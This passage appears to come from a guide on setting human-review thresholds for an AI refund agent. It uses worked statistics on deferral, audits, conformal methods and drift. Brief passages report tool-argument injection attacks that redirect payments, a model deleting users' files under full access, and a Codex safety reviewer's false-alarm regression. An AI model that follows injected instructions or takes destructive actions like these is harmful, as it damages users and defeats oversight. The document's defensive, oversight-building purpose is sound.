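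The second and third rows are so close that they would swap places if reviewers caught 75% of wrong refunds instead of 80%. The retailer can improve the ranking more by using each refund's actual amount. In the earlier breakdown by size, 225 of the 375 flagged refunds averaged 15 dollars, with an expected loss of 3.60 dollars each. Reviewing unflagged payout changes instead of those 225 refunds would avert about 1,000 dollars more a week.

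The original ranking leaves 775 payout changes unreviewed, although reviewing each one would prevent an average of $7.31 in losses and cost $4. Hiring enough people to review them all would save about $2,570 a week after review costs, if reviewers still caught 80% of errors. That rate might fall, because reviewers may become less alert when errors are rarer. About 20% of the first 600 cases are wrong, but the other 775 would add only 18 errors and lower the share to 10%.

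Reviewers can also cover more cases by working faster, but this can easily reduce the losses they prevent. Suppose the same team could do 600 quick reviews and catch half the errors, or 400 slower ones and catch 80%. The quick reviews would prevent about $8,260 in losses a week and the slower ones $11,710, because the 200 cases dropped are the least valuable to review. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

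### Would a person do better on this case?

Reviewers catch errors much more often in some cases than in others, and a single catch rate hides this. A reviewer can easily see that the retailer has already refunded an item, but may be no better than the agent at judging from a photo whether a vase broke in transit. Researchers who study learning to defer therefore consider both how likely the model is to be wrong and whether a person would do better on the particular case.

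Suppose a wrong refund loses the retailer $40. If one refund has a 15% chance of being a duplicate and reviewers catch 80% of duplicates, a review prevents an average loss of 0.15 × 0.80 × $40, or $4.80. Another refund depends on a photo and has a 30% chance of being wrong, but reviewers catch only 30% of such errors, so a review prevents an average loss of $3.60. If a review costs $4, only the first refund is worth reviewing, even though the second is twice as likely to be wrong. For the second, the retailer would gain more by asking the customer for a better photo.

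To learn such a rule, a company needs cases with the right answer, the model's answer and the reviewer's answer. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most methods learn from a fixed set of past cases. A retailer with few confirmed errors can start by estimating one catch rate for each of four or five common kinds of error, which takes far less data than modeling every reviewer.

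*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) points out that early work mostly ignored how many cases people can handle. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) divides the work into batches, such as days, and limits how many cases each person receives per batch. A limit on the monthly total wouldn't prevent overload on a single day. The retailer's 600 reviews a week come to 120 on each of five working days, so 200 flagged cases on a Monday would be too many even in a quiet week.

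### When cases have to wait

A case sent to a busy team also delays the cases behind it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add this delay to the cost rule. In their model, a case should go to an expert when the probability that the AI is correct is below

1 − M/c_e

where c_e is the cost of an error. M is the cost of a review plus the expected increase in future costs from adding one more case to the queue. This is the original rule with M in place of c_l, so a longer queue means that the AI needs less confidence to act alone. The model assumes that experts are always right. With fallible reviewers, the limit on the chance of error becomes M/(h × c_e).

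Total waiting time grows faster than the queue. If reviewers finish one case per period, the waits for ten cases add up to 55 periods, and the waits for 20 add up to 210. In tests on medical exam questions, whenever experts couldn't finish each case before the next arrived, a rule that ignored the queue did clearly worse than one that accounted for it.

The retailer's team reviews 15 cases an hour in a 40-hour week. Suppose each hour of delay does 50 cents of damage to a customer's goodwill. With 60 cases waiting, a new case waits four hours, which raises the cost of its review from $4 to $6. A flagged refund is still worth reviewing, because the review prevents $7.68 in losses. With 120 cases waiting, the cost rises to $8, and the refund should go through without review. A flagged payout change is worth reviewing at either queue length. These figures leave out the delay each review adds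 to later cases, which would lower the queue length at which review stops being worthwhile for both refunds and payout changes.

Filling all 600 reviews with urgent cases would leave no room for busy hours. In the simplest textbook model, where cases arrive at random and review times vary widely, 500 urgent cases a week would wait about 20 minutes each on average. With 594, the average wait would be more than six hours. The team should therefore review the 500 flagged cases first and check unflagged payout changes only when nothing else is waiting. If the retailer holds payments for three days after an account change, as suggested earlier, those checks can wait for a quiet hour without delaying anyone further.

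## How is a first threshold set and checked?

A retailer could tell its software to send a refund to a person for review whenever the critic's confidence is below 80%. Nobody will know how many wrong refunds this rule lets through until people have checked refunds both above and below 80%.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tested a similar rule on language models that judge which of two texts people prefer. Their target was 90% agreement with people, so they accepted GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 90%. On summaries, the accepted verdicts met the target in only 42% of 1,000 random splits of the data. On chatbot answers, with the target and the confidence threshold both set at 85%, they met it in 0.1% of splits.

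### What counts as an error

The retailer first needs a written definition of a wrong refund. A refund might count as wrong if the policy doesn't allow it, the amount is incorrect, or the money goes to the wrong card. If the policy allows either a refund or a replacement, a refund isn't wrong just because an employee would have sent a replacement.

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which support staff accepted or corrected the steps an agent suggested. The researchers estimated that 37.2% of 9,370 rejections reflected the employee's preferences or optional steps. A company that counted every rejection as an error would send too many cases to people.

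Two people should label some of the same cases independently. At the Brazilian bank Nubank, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, require a minimum level of agreement among people before they trust an automated judge. One measure they describe is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

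This correction matters when errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers each mark 5 of 100 refunds as wrong, but only 2 of those refunds are marked by both. They agree on 94% of refunds, but chance alone would produce 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.37. Gupta and colleagues give 0.8 as an example of high agreement. The retailer should clarify its definition of a wrong refund before it labels hundreds more cases.

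### Running the agent in shadow mode

The retailer can run the agent on past cases, but these may differ from today's. In shadow mode, the agent proposes an action for each live case, the software records the proposal without carrying it out, and a person decides the case as usual. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends shadow mode because it tests a system on the real mix of cases.

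The retailer should hide the agent's proposals from the people who decide. Otherwise some of them will copy the agent, which will make it look more accurate than it is. The hospital study *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* hid the system's output from radiologists and examined it afterwards.

When the agent and the employee disagree, a second person can compare both decisions with the policy. That person should also check some cases where the agent and employee agree, because both may have made the same mistake. According to *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), shadow mode can also reveal missing data, unnecessary handoffs and unnoticed correction work by employees.

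Shadow mode is less useful for whole conversations, because if the agent would have asked a different question, nobody knows how the customer would have answered. Borovkov and colleagues therefore added an intermediate stage, in which the agent carried out steps a critic approved, but a person reviewed the final action in each session.

The critic's threshold was set on feedback kept out of its training, so that staff would accept a target share, such as 90%, of the actions it approved. In full use, the system completed 45% of sessions without staff. Average staff time per customer fell from 227 to 139 seconds, with no significant change in quality.

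*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI, finds that methods for such silent trials vary widely and lack a common standard. The retailer should therefore write down the length, sample size and conditions for passing before the trial starts.

### Choosing a point on the curve

The retailer should split its checked cases by time. With eight weeks of data, it could use four weeks to fit the combined score, two to choose a threshold and the last two to check it once. The agent and the critic must stay the same from the fifth week on, because the check applies only to the version that produced the cases.

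The next step is to plot the number of wrong refunds let through against the number of refunds reviewed. This invented example uses 1,000 checked refunds, of which 50 are wrong. A review costs $4, a missed error costs $40, and reviewers catch every error in the refunds they review.

| Lowest score released | Refunds reviewed | Refunds released | Wrong refunds released | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
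| 99% | 750 | 250 | 1 (0.4%) | $3,040 |
| 97% | 600 | 400 | 4 (1.0%) | $2,560 |
| 95% | 400 | 600 | 9 (1.5%) | $1,960 |
| 90% | 200 | 800 | 18 (2.3%) | $1,520 |
| 80% | 100 | 900 | 27 (3.0%) | $1,480 |
| No threshold | 0 | 1,000 | 50 (5.0%) | $2,000 |

The cheapest threshold in this data is 80%. Moving from 90% to 80% saves $400 in reviews and lets through nine more errors, which cost $360. Releasing the last 100 refunds would save another $400 but add 23 errors, which cost $920. The difference between 80% and 90% is only $40, the cost of a single error, so the data can't show which is really cheaper. The retailer could reasonably choose 90%.

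The retailer might instead set a ceiling on errors, such as at most 3% of released refunds being wrong. The 80% threshold just meets this ceiling in the sample, but the error rate could easily be higher on other refunds.

### How many cases does a small team need?

If the true error rate is r, the chance of finding no errors in n random cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, a random sample of 300 cases would contain no errors about 5% of the time. Finding none in 300 therefore supports an upper limit of about 1% on the error rate, at 95% confidence.

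If the sample contains errors, it has to be larger to support the same limit.

| Most errors allowed | Cases needed for a 1% limit | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | 22% |
| 1 | about 475 | 31% |
| 2 | about 630 | 39% |
| 3 | about 775 | 46% |

The last column shows that small tests often reject a good system. With 300 cases, payout changes would fail the test almost four times in five even if their error rate were half the permitted rate. A failed test may therefore mean only that the retailer has too little data.

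The retailer has to choose one row in advance. If it finds an error in the first 300 cases, extends the sample to 475, and keeps extending until the system passes, an unsafe system gets up to four chances. This raises the risk of wrongly passing a system with a true error rate of 1% from 5% to about 11%.

These limits also assume that cases are independent. Three wrong refunds caused by one misread policy in the same conversation provide less evidence than three separate errors. The retailer can avoid this problem by drawing one refund at random from each conversation.

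### Finding enough rare errors

A random sample of 300 from all 10,000 weekly actions would contain about 30 payout changes. If 5% of payout changes are wrong, only one or two of those 30 would be errors. The retailer should therefore sample payout changes separately, and can also check a larger share of the suspicious ones.

For example, it could check 100 of the 125 payout changes that the critic flags each week and 200 of the 875 unflagged ones. Suppose it finds 24 errors in the flagged group and 5 in the unflagged group. The raw error rate, 29 in 300 or 9.7%, is too high because flagged changes are overrepresented in the sample. Each flagged change checked represents 1.25 changes from that week, and each unflagged one represents 4.375. With these weights, the estimate is 52 errors in 1,000 changes, or 5.2%.

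The additional errors help fit the score, but the estimate of the risk of releasing unflagged changes still depends on the 200 unflagged cases. Five errors in those 200 cases put the upper limit on the error rate at about 5%, far above the 1% at which reviewing a payout change pays for itself.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives another way to correct for a test set that has a higher share of errors than live use. The share of live actions that are wrong and released equals the live error rate times the share of wrong actions that the threshold releases. If 5% of payout changes are wrong and the threshold releases 40% of those, then 2% of all payout changes are wrong and released. This works only if errors in the test resemble those in live use.

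Shaikh derives a related limit on the extra loss from basing decisions on estimated signal frequencies. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations from successful or failed runs, whichever group is smaller, so halving it takes four times as many observations from that group. Once a retailer has plenty of correct refunds, checking more of them helps much less than finding more wrong ones.

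### Testing several thresholds with Learn then Test

Trying many thresholds on the same data makes an unsafe one more likely to pass by luck. If 20 unsafe thresholds each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Thresholds tested on the same cases have overlapping results, so the actual figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this. The method needs a finished score, a list of candidate thresholds, and checked cases that were not used to build the score. The company also chooses a ceiling on the error rate, α, and an acceptable chance of wrongly approving a threshold, δ. The method then has four steps.

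1. For each threshold, start from the assumption that its true error rate is above α.
2. Calculate a p-value, which here is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly α.
3. Approve a threshold only if its p-value is small enough after correcting for the number of thresholds tested. The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, requires a p-value of at most δ divided by that number.
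4. Choose any approved threshold, such as the one that needs the fewest reviews. If there are none, people keep reviewing every case.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every approved threshold has a true error rate of α or less. The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, although a poor score may leave no threshold to approve. But it requires the checked cases to be independent and to come from the same mix as future cases.

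The Bonferroni correction can require a much larger sample. With 20 thresholds, a 1% error ceiling and 95% confidence, even a threshold that releases no errors needs about 600 released cases in the sample, compared with 300 without the correction.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this problem. The company orders the thresholds before it sees the data, usually from strictest to loosest. It then tests each one at the full δ and stops at the first failure.

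For the 1,000 refunds, with a 3% ceiling and a δ of 5%, the p-values are 0.4% at the 99% threshold, 0.7% at 97%, 1.4% at 95% and 12% at 90%. The test stops at 90% because the p-value is above δ, so the retailer uses 95%. The ceiling and its guarantee add $480 to the total cost, raising it from $1,480 to $1,960. The extra $480 may be worth paying if an error can hurt a customer in ways the $40 doesn't cover.

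A company that keeps rewriting the critic's prompt after looking at its mistakes is also testing many candidates, but without a list fixed in advance. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) extends the method to this situation. A simpler solution is to finish the prompt first and then test it on new cases.

### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) offers a simpler calculation with a weaker guarantee. The company needs n checked cases, a ceiling α and a loss for each case. The loss must never rise as the threshold gets stricter, and it must have a known maximum, B.

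1. Add up the losses at each threshold.
2. Add B, as if there were one more case with the worst possible result.
3. Choose the loosest threshold that satisfies the condition below.

(total loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

For refunds, the loss can be 1 if the agent releases a wrong refund and 0 otherwise. Suppose the retailer wants released errors to be at most 2% of all refunds. At the 90% threshold, the result is (18 + 1)/1,001, or 1.9%, which is within the limit. At 80%, it is (27 + 1)/1,001, or 2.8%, so the retailer chooses 90%.

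This ceiling applies to all refunds, including those that people review. A stricter threshold can raise the error rate among released refunds, because it may hold back mostly correct ones. The retailer should use Learn then Test to control that rate.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that unless the loss falls steadily, the true risk can be almost as high as B. One remedy is to replace each case's loss at a given threshold with its highest value at that threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) bases a broader guarantee on stability, which roughly means that adding one case changes the result very little.

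The guarantee is also only an average over both the checked cases and the next case, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. In a test on medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues aimed to miss at most 10% of the pixels that showed polyps. Over 1,000 random splits, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results followed a bell curve, the miss rate was above 10% in about 45% of the splits, though some of that variation came from the limited number of test images.

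The retailer could measure the loss in dollars, but large refunds could then make the amount added in step 2 too big. If a wrong refund can cost $5,000, step 2 adds about $5 per refund with 1,000 checked cases, which is more than the $2 average loss from reviewing nothing. If every refund above $50 already goes to a person, step 2 adds only 5 cents.

Conformal risk control assumes that cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling past and future cases wouldn't change their statistical pattern. A new returns policy would break this assumption and the one behind Learn then Test.

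### What "Trust or Escalate" found

Jung and colleagues applied fixed-sequence testing to the judging task described earlier. They used 500 labeled cases to set the thresholds and allowed a 10% chance of missing the target. The table shows the share of verdicts each method accepted and how often the accepted verdicts met the target.

| Method | Summaries, 90% target | Chatbot answers, 85% target |
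|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, confidence taken at face value | 89.6% accepted, target met in 42.0% of splits | 95.2% accepted, target met in 0.1% |
| GPT-4, observed rate on target | 57.7% accepted, target met in 47.5% | 60.9% accepted, target met in 54.4% |
| Three models, fixed-sequence testing | 55.7% accepted, target met in 90.8% | 63.2% accepted, target met in 91.0% |

If the threshold is chosen so that its observed error rate just meets the target, the true error rate will exceed the target about half the time, because the true rate is about as likely to be above the observed rate as below it. The full method met the target about as often as intended and accepted a similar share of verdicts. It also used a different confidence measure and several models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the statistical test.

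The method starts with a small model and passes uncertain cases to a larger one. Each model judges a case up to five times, with examples from a different human annotator each time, and its confidence depends on how much these judgments agree. On chatbot answers, the five-prompt version cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once. The additional prompts added little, since a one-prompt version cost 0.66 times as much as asking GPT-4 once and still accepted 60.9% of verdicts.

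People also disagreed more about the cases that the method did not judge. The majority view had 81.5% support on those cases and 90.2% on the cases the method judged. A retailer that sends its hardest refunds to one reviewer may therefore get a less reliable answer than it expects.

The method can be harder to use when a judge has many options. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that higher confidence became a less reliable sign of agreement as the number of candidates rose from 5 to 20. The paper's approach first narrows the candidates to a shortlist, then chooses one or abstains. It accepted more cases and succeeded more often. A critic that only decides whether a refund is right or wrong avoids this problem.

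The software can also gather more evidence before asking a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let an uncertain judge search the web and try again, with a separate threshold for each attempt. The retailer's critic could similarly check the delivery record before the software asks a person to review a refund. The paper's proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but its main procedure searches many pairs on the same data. The paper also reports a stricter version with a Bonferroni correction.

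*CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate phone apps. It carries out low-risk actions and sends the rest to a second component, which can ask the user to confirm. This setup is closer to an approval gate than the judging tests are.

### Separate thresholds for each tool

A single error-rate ceiling for all actions can hide serious errors in a small class. The retailer takes 10,000 actions a week, so a 1% ceiling permits 100 errors. If all 100 were in payout changes, one payout change in ten would be wrong, costing $40,000 a week.

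Rahman and colleagues found the same problem within tool calls. They studied attacks in which outside text changes an argument, such as the recipient of a payment. In one benchmark, a method with a 10% ceiling on violations overall let them through in only 2.9% of all fields, but those included every attacked recipient or account field. They recommend a separate threshold for each kind of argument.

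Separate thresholds need enough data for each group. Rahman and colleagues had only about 91 examples of passwords and other credentials, enough to support a limit of about 3% but not 1%. They reached 1% by combining credentials with other high-risk arguments, but the guarantee covers the combined group, not credentials alone. Their method blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless fields, compared with 6.6% for a simpler check of each argument without a statistical guarantee.

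The retailer can run out of data if it divides cases too finely. Three tools, four customer groups and five languages make 60 combinations. If 3,000 checked cases were spread evenly, each combination would have 50. Even with no errors in those 50 cases, the upper limit on the error rate would be 5.8%. For all 60 limits to hold at once with 95% confidence, each would have to rise to about 13%.

The retailer should start with one threshold per tool. It can split refunds further if a group is large enough to test and has a clearly different error rate. In the earlier sample, 2.5% of unflagged payout changes were wrong. More data alone is unlikely to bring that rate under a 1% ceiling, so people should keep reviewing all payout changes.

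## How should thresholds change once the agent is in use?

Suppose the retailer adopts the 90% threshold from the earlier sample of 1,000 refunds. Out of 3,000 refunds a week, people review the 600 that score below 90% and stop 96 wrong ones. The agent issues the other 2,400 alone, and 54 of those are wrong. If a new product catalog led the agent to make 54 more errors a week that the critic missed, the retailer would lose another $2,160 a week with no visible change in the review queue.

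This change is an example of drift, in which the cases, the agent or the reviewers change over time and make an old threshold wrong. To notice drift, the retailer has to check some of the refunds that its rules don't send to a person.

### Why reviewed cases give a skewed picture

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the right answer for a case, and whether anyone learns it depends on an earlier decision about that case. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court can see whether a defendant turns up for trial only if the defendant isn't in jail. The retailer has the reverse problem, because it learns the right answer only for the refunds it holds back.

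Retraining a model on whatever labels exist, which *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls the naive solution, can teach it the wrong pattern. Suppose the retailer reviews every refund with a critic flag or a repeat contact. In the earlier table of flags and contacts, 9.5% of all refunds after a repeat contact were wrong, compared with 4.5% after a first contact. Among the reviewed refunds, the figures are 9.5% and 22.4%, because reviewers see a first-contact refund only if the critic flags it. A model trained on contact history in the reviewed cases would therefore treat a repeat contact as a sign that a refund is safer.

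Adding the critic's flag to the model would fix this mistake, but it wouldn't help if employees also pull cases out of the queue for reasons the software doesn't record, such as a customer's odd phrasing. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such reasons leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

Statisticians often correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case it underrepresents. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this often fails with selective labels, even when there are no hidden reasons. Under the retailer's threshold, for example, a refund that scores 96% is never reviewed, so the sample contains no such refunds to weight more heavily.

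*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for getting a single estimate. Every kind of case must have a real chance of being labeled, and among cases with the same recorded information, that chance can't depend on what the label would be. A random audit meets both conditions by design.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest also using decisions that experts make consistently as labels. If experienced reviewers always refuse refunds on opened software, the retailer could treat an unreviewed refund of this kind as wrong. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a version of this idea in simulated child-welfare screening with missing outcomes. The method did best in every setting except the one the paper identifies as its failure mode. It also copies any mistake the experts share, so it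 can supplement an audit but not replace one.

### What a 5% audit can measure

To audit the agent, the software randomly picks 5% of the refunds that the agent issued alone, and a person checks them. That is 120 of the 2,400 refunds, and checking them costs $480 a week. Each refund had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so each audited refund represents 20 refunds. If the auditor finds three errors, the retailer estimates that 60 of the 2,400 were wrong.

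The estimate is right on average but varies widely from week to week. With 54 true errors, the auditor would find between zero and five in 95% of weeks, which would put the estimate between 0 and 100. In about one week in 16, the auditor would find none. Averaging four weeks of estimates halves the typical error, from 32 refunds to 16, but a sudden change then takes longer to show.

Auditors make mistakes too. If they catch 80% of the errors in their sample, the retailer has to divide its estimate by 0.8. Auditors also shouldn't skip cases that take a long time to check, because those may contain the most errors.

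The retailer can audit some refunds at a higher rate than others if it records each refund's chance of being audited. Whether to raise the threshold to 95%, for example, depends on the 600 weekly refunds that score between 90% and 95%, about 27 of which are wrong. Auditing 20% of these and 2% of the other 1,800 would take 156 checks a week. Each audited refund would then have a weight of 5 in the first group and 50 in the second, the number of refunds it represents.

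This gives four times as much information about the 600 refunds in question, but the typical error in the estimate for all 2,400 rises from 32 to 38, because each mistake found among the safer-looking refunds now counts as 50. The retailer should therefore keep the plain 5% audit running and add extra checks near the threshold only when it is considering a change.

### Approvals, complaints and repeat contacts

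Companies already have plenty of free labels, but all are flawed. Approvals are unreliable because reviewers miss errors. If reviewers approve half the wrong refunds they see, a model trained on their approvals learns to treat those refunds as correct and releases similar ones.

Complaints miss every error that favors the customer. Suppose 36 of the 54 unreviewed errors are overpayments and 18 are underpayments, and half of the underpaid customers complain, so the retailer receives nine complaints. If the agent then becomes more generous and makes 60 overpayments and 10 underpayments, complaints fall from nine to five while errors rise from 54 to 70.

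The review itself can cause repeat contacts. A customer whose refund waits four hours in the queue may write again to ask where it is. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that an organization sees only the outcome of the decision it made, so the retailer can't know whether this customer would have written again without the review.

These signs are still useful because some arrive before the next audit. If complaints jump from nine a week to 30, the retailer should look at them that day, but it shouldn't use them to estimate the error rate.

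### Updating the threshold after every case

If the retailer learned promptly whether each refund was right, software could adjust the threshold continuously. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a simple way to do this for prediction sets, which are ranges or lists of answers meant to contain the true one with a chosen frequency. The method adjusts its target frequency and then uses recent scores to set a cut-off. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) describes a version that adjusts the cut-off directly, which is closer to what the retailer needs.

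Suppose the retailer wants the agent's unreviewed errors to be 2% of all refunds or less, and it chooses a step size of 0.05. After each refund, the software calculates

new threshold = old threshold + 0.05 × (error − 0.02)

where "error" is 1 if the agent issued a wrong refund alone and 0 otherwise. Refunds that people reviewed count as 0. Each error raises the required score by 0.049, and every other refund lowers it by 0.001. Starting at 0.900, one error raises the threshold to 0.949, and 49 refunds without an error bring it back. The threshold therefore holds steady when one refund in 50 is an unreviewed error, which is the 2% target.

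The method is appealing because its guarantee makes no assumptions about the data, so it holds even if policies, customers and the agent change. In the retailer's version, the argument takes three steps.

1. Once the threshold is above 1, people review everything, so there are no more unreviewed errors and the threshold has to fall. It can therefore never exceed 1.049, which is 0.149 above the starting point.
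2. Over 3,000 refunds, the total movement is 0.05 × errors − 0.001 × 3,000.
3. That total is at most 0.149, so there can be at most 62 errors, compared with a target of 60.

Gibbs and Candès prove a limit for the original method on how far the observed error rate can be above or below the target. With the same target and step size, the rate over 3,000 cases stays within about 0.7 percentage points of 2%.

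The guarantee covers only the average over the whole stream of cases, so all 62 errors could fall on one afternoon or affect only new customers. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore describes it as weaker than the guarantees that hold when the data change less. The guarantee also doesn't limit the number of reviews. With a useless critic, the method would meet its target by sending most refunds to people.

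A step of 0.05 is also too large for this retailer. In the earlier sample, moving the threshold from 90% to 95% raised the share of refunds under review from 20% to 40%. With about 11 unreviewed errors each working day, the review queue would swing between those levels all day. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 in their experiments. At the retailer, an error would then raise the threshold by half a percentage point, but the cap for 3,000 refunds would rise from 62 errors to 80.

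Experiments give some evidence that the method works in practice. Gibbs and Candès predicted ranges for the volatility of 12 stocks, aiming to be right 90% of the time. A fixed method missed that target badly for some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method stayed close to 90% for all 12.

### When labels are missing or late

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that existing methods that make no assumptions about how the data change usually need the true answer after every case. The retailer doesn't get the true answer for every case. If it counted only the errors it heard about, and heard about half of them, the threshold would settle where the true error rate was 4%.

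A better version updates the threshold only on a random 5% of all refunds. The sample represents all refunds, but the software makes 150 updates a week instead of 3,000. It would detect about three unreviewed errors a week, so the threshold would change slowly and partly by chance.

Delayed feedback weakens the method further. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that updating with a fixed delay amounts to running several separate thresholds in rotation. If each result arrives five cases late, case 6 uses the result of case 1, case 7 uses the result of case 2, and so on. The long-run guarantee still holds, but each threshold is updated on only a fifth of the cases. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) also handles late results by running several copies of its method in rotation.

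If the retailer learned about every refund, but a week late, it would in effect be running 3,000 thresholds, each updated once a week. After a year, the limit on unreviewed errors from the argument above would be about 7.7% of refunds, which is no help because only 5% of refunds are wrong to begin with.

*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) allows answers to arrive up to a fixed number of rounds late and discards any that arrive after that. Parts of its bound grow in proportion to the permitted delay. A retailer that set the limit at one month would never count a refund that a customer disputed after two months.

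How much a delay matters depends on how long conditions last. If a wave of fraud lasts three days and labels take a week, the retailer tightens its threshold after the fraudsters have left. A week's delay matters much less if a change lasts for months. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time over which past information stays useful. In their simulations, this ratio predicted overall performance well for one kind of persistence and less well for two others.

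Because labels are so scarce and late, the retailer should use the audit to revise its refund threshold every four weeks instead of after every case. Automatic updating suits decisions where a label arrives for nearly every case within minutes.

### Which changes call for a fresh test

Some drift appears only in the data, but companies often cause drift themselves by switching to a new version on a known date. In those cases, they can test the new version before relying on the old threshold.

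| Change | Why the old threshold may fail | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| New agent model | It makes different errors, which the critic may not recognize | Run it in shadow mode |
| New critic model or prompt | The same score means something else | Rescore stored cases with known answers |
| New or altered tool | An error may cost more | Classify it again and have people review every call |
| New refund policy | Old labels follow the old policy | Relabel old cases and check new ones |
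| Different mix of customers | Groups have different error rates | Reweight old cases and audit new groups more |

Changing a critic's prompt can cause trouble even if the critic still ranks refunds exactly as before. If every score drops by five points, a threshold of 90% catches every refund that would previously have scored below 95%, and the number of reviews doubles from 600 to 1,200 a week.

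A new agent model can make new kinds of mistakes. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 deleted users' files. The model usually deleted the user's home folder by mistake while trying to set up a temporary folder. These deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access, without the sandbox or Auto-review. Software limits, such as a cap on refund totals, should therefore stay in place even when the agent seems to improve.

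If only the mix of customers changes, the retailer may not need new labels. Suppose 8% of new customers' refunds are wrong, compared with 4% of other customers'. If new customers grow from a quarter of refunds to half, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 6%, which the retailer can calculate by reweighting old cases. Gibbs and Candès note that this works only if the relationship between the signals and the answer stays the same. Reweighting would fail if the new customers came from an outside marketplace whose order numbers confused the agent.

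The threshold can also change how customers behave, for example when they learn to keep each claim under the $50 limit. A company that retrains its model is then learning from behavior that its previous model helped shape. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* studies this problem together with missing labels.

### The Codex update of July 2026

OpenAI appears to have had this kind of trouble with a new prompt for Codex Auto-review. Vaughan reports in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* that Codex version 0.144.0 introduced the prompt on 9 July 2026, and that the reviewer then treated ordinary uploads to private repositories as attempts to steal data. OpenAI restored the old reviewer on 13 July in version 0.144.2.

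The evidence for the reversal is stronger than the evidence for the false alarms. Vaughan, who writes a blog about Codex, quotes the phrase "rolling back a prompting regression" from OpenAI's release note for version 0.144.2. The quoted note doesn't mention false alarms, and Vaughan doesn't say how many uploads were blocked. He also mixes complaints about a separate OpenAI classifier for cyber risks into his account of the episode.

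Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.144.0 Release Guide* (2026) doesn't list the new prompt among the changes. The guide's update command names Anthropic as the publisher of OpenAI's software, so his details need confirmation. The account is evidence of a rollback within four days, but not of how many harmless actions the new prompt blocked.

According to the quoted note, OpenAI restored the reviewer's policy, the format of its requests and the behavior of its tools. The retailer should likewise save the critic's model, prompt, threshold and tool settings as one version, so it can restore them together.

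A simple test can catch a large jump in false alarms, even though, as Vaughan argues, no set of tests can guarantee that a new prompt is better in every respect. Running a new prompt on 500 routine refunds costs $115, or 23 cents per refund. If the old prompt flagged 50 of them and the new one flags 150, the retailer should find out why before using the new prompt.

A company that buys its critic from a supplier may not control when the critic changes. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists nine versions of Codex between 27 October and 18 November, and the last version includes three changes to the code around the reviewer. The retailer should stay on one version where the supplier allows this, and rerun the same 500 refunds after each update.

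### Loosening slowly and tightening quickly

The retailer should widen the agent's autonomy for one tool and one step at a time. Selective labels help here because people already review the refunds that a looser threshold would release. About 300 refunds a week score between 80% and 90%, so after four weeks the retailer has about 1,200 reviewed cases in that range without doing any extra reviews.

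If 108 of those refunds are wrong, the error rate is 9%, just below the 10% at which a review saves as much as it costs. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 11%, and releasing these refunds would save only $120 a week, so the retailer can reasonably leave the threshold alone. If the saving were larger, it could release a random half first and compare it with the half that people still review, because releasing everything would remove most of the labels.

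Some actions may always need human review. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that use Claude Code's auto mode. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto switches it off for work on live infrastructure and checks each tool call himself. A manager at Garner Health configured it not to approve messages to other people. These are Anthropic's own case studies of satisfied customers, so they show how careful users set limits but not how often those limits prevent harm.

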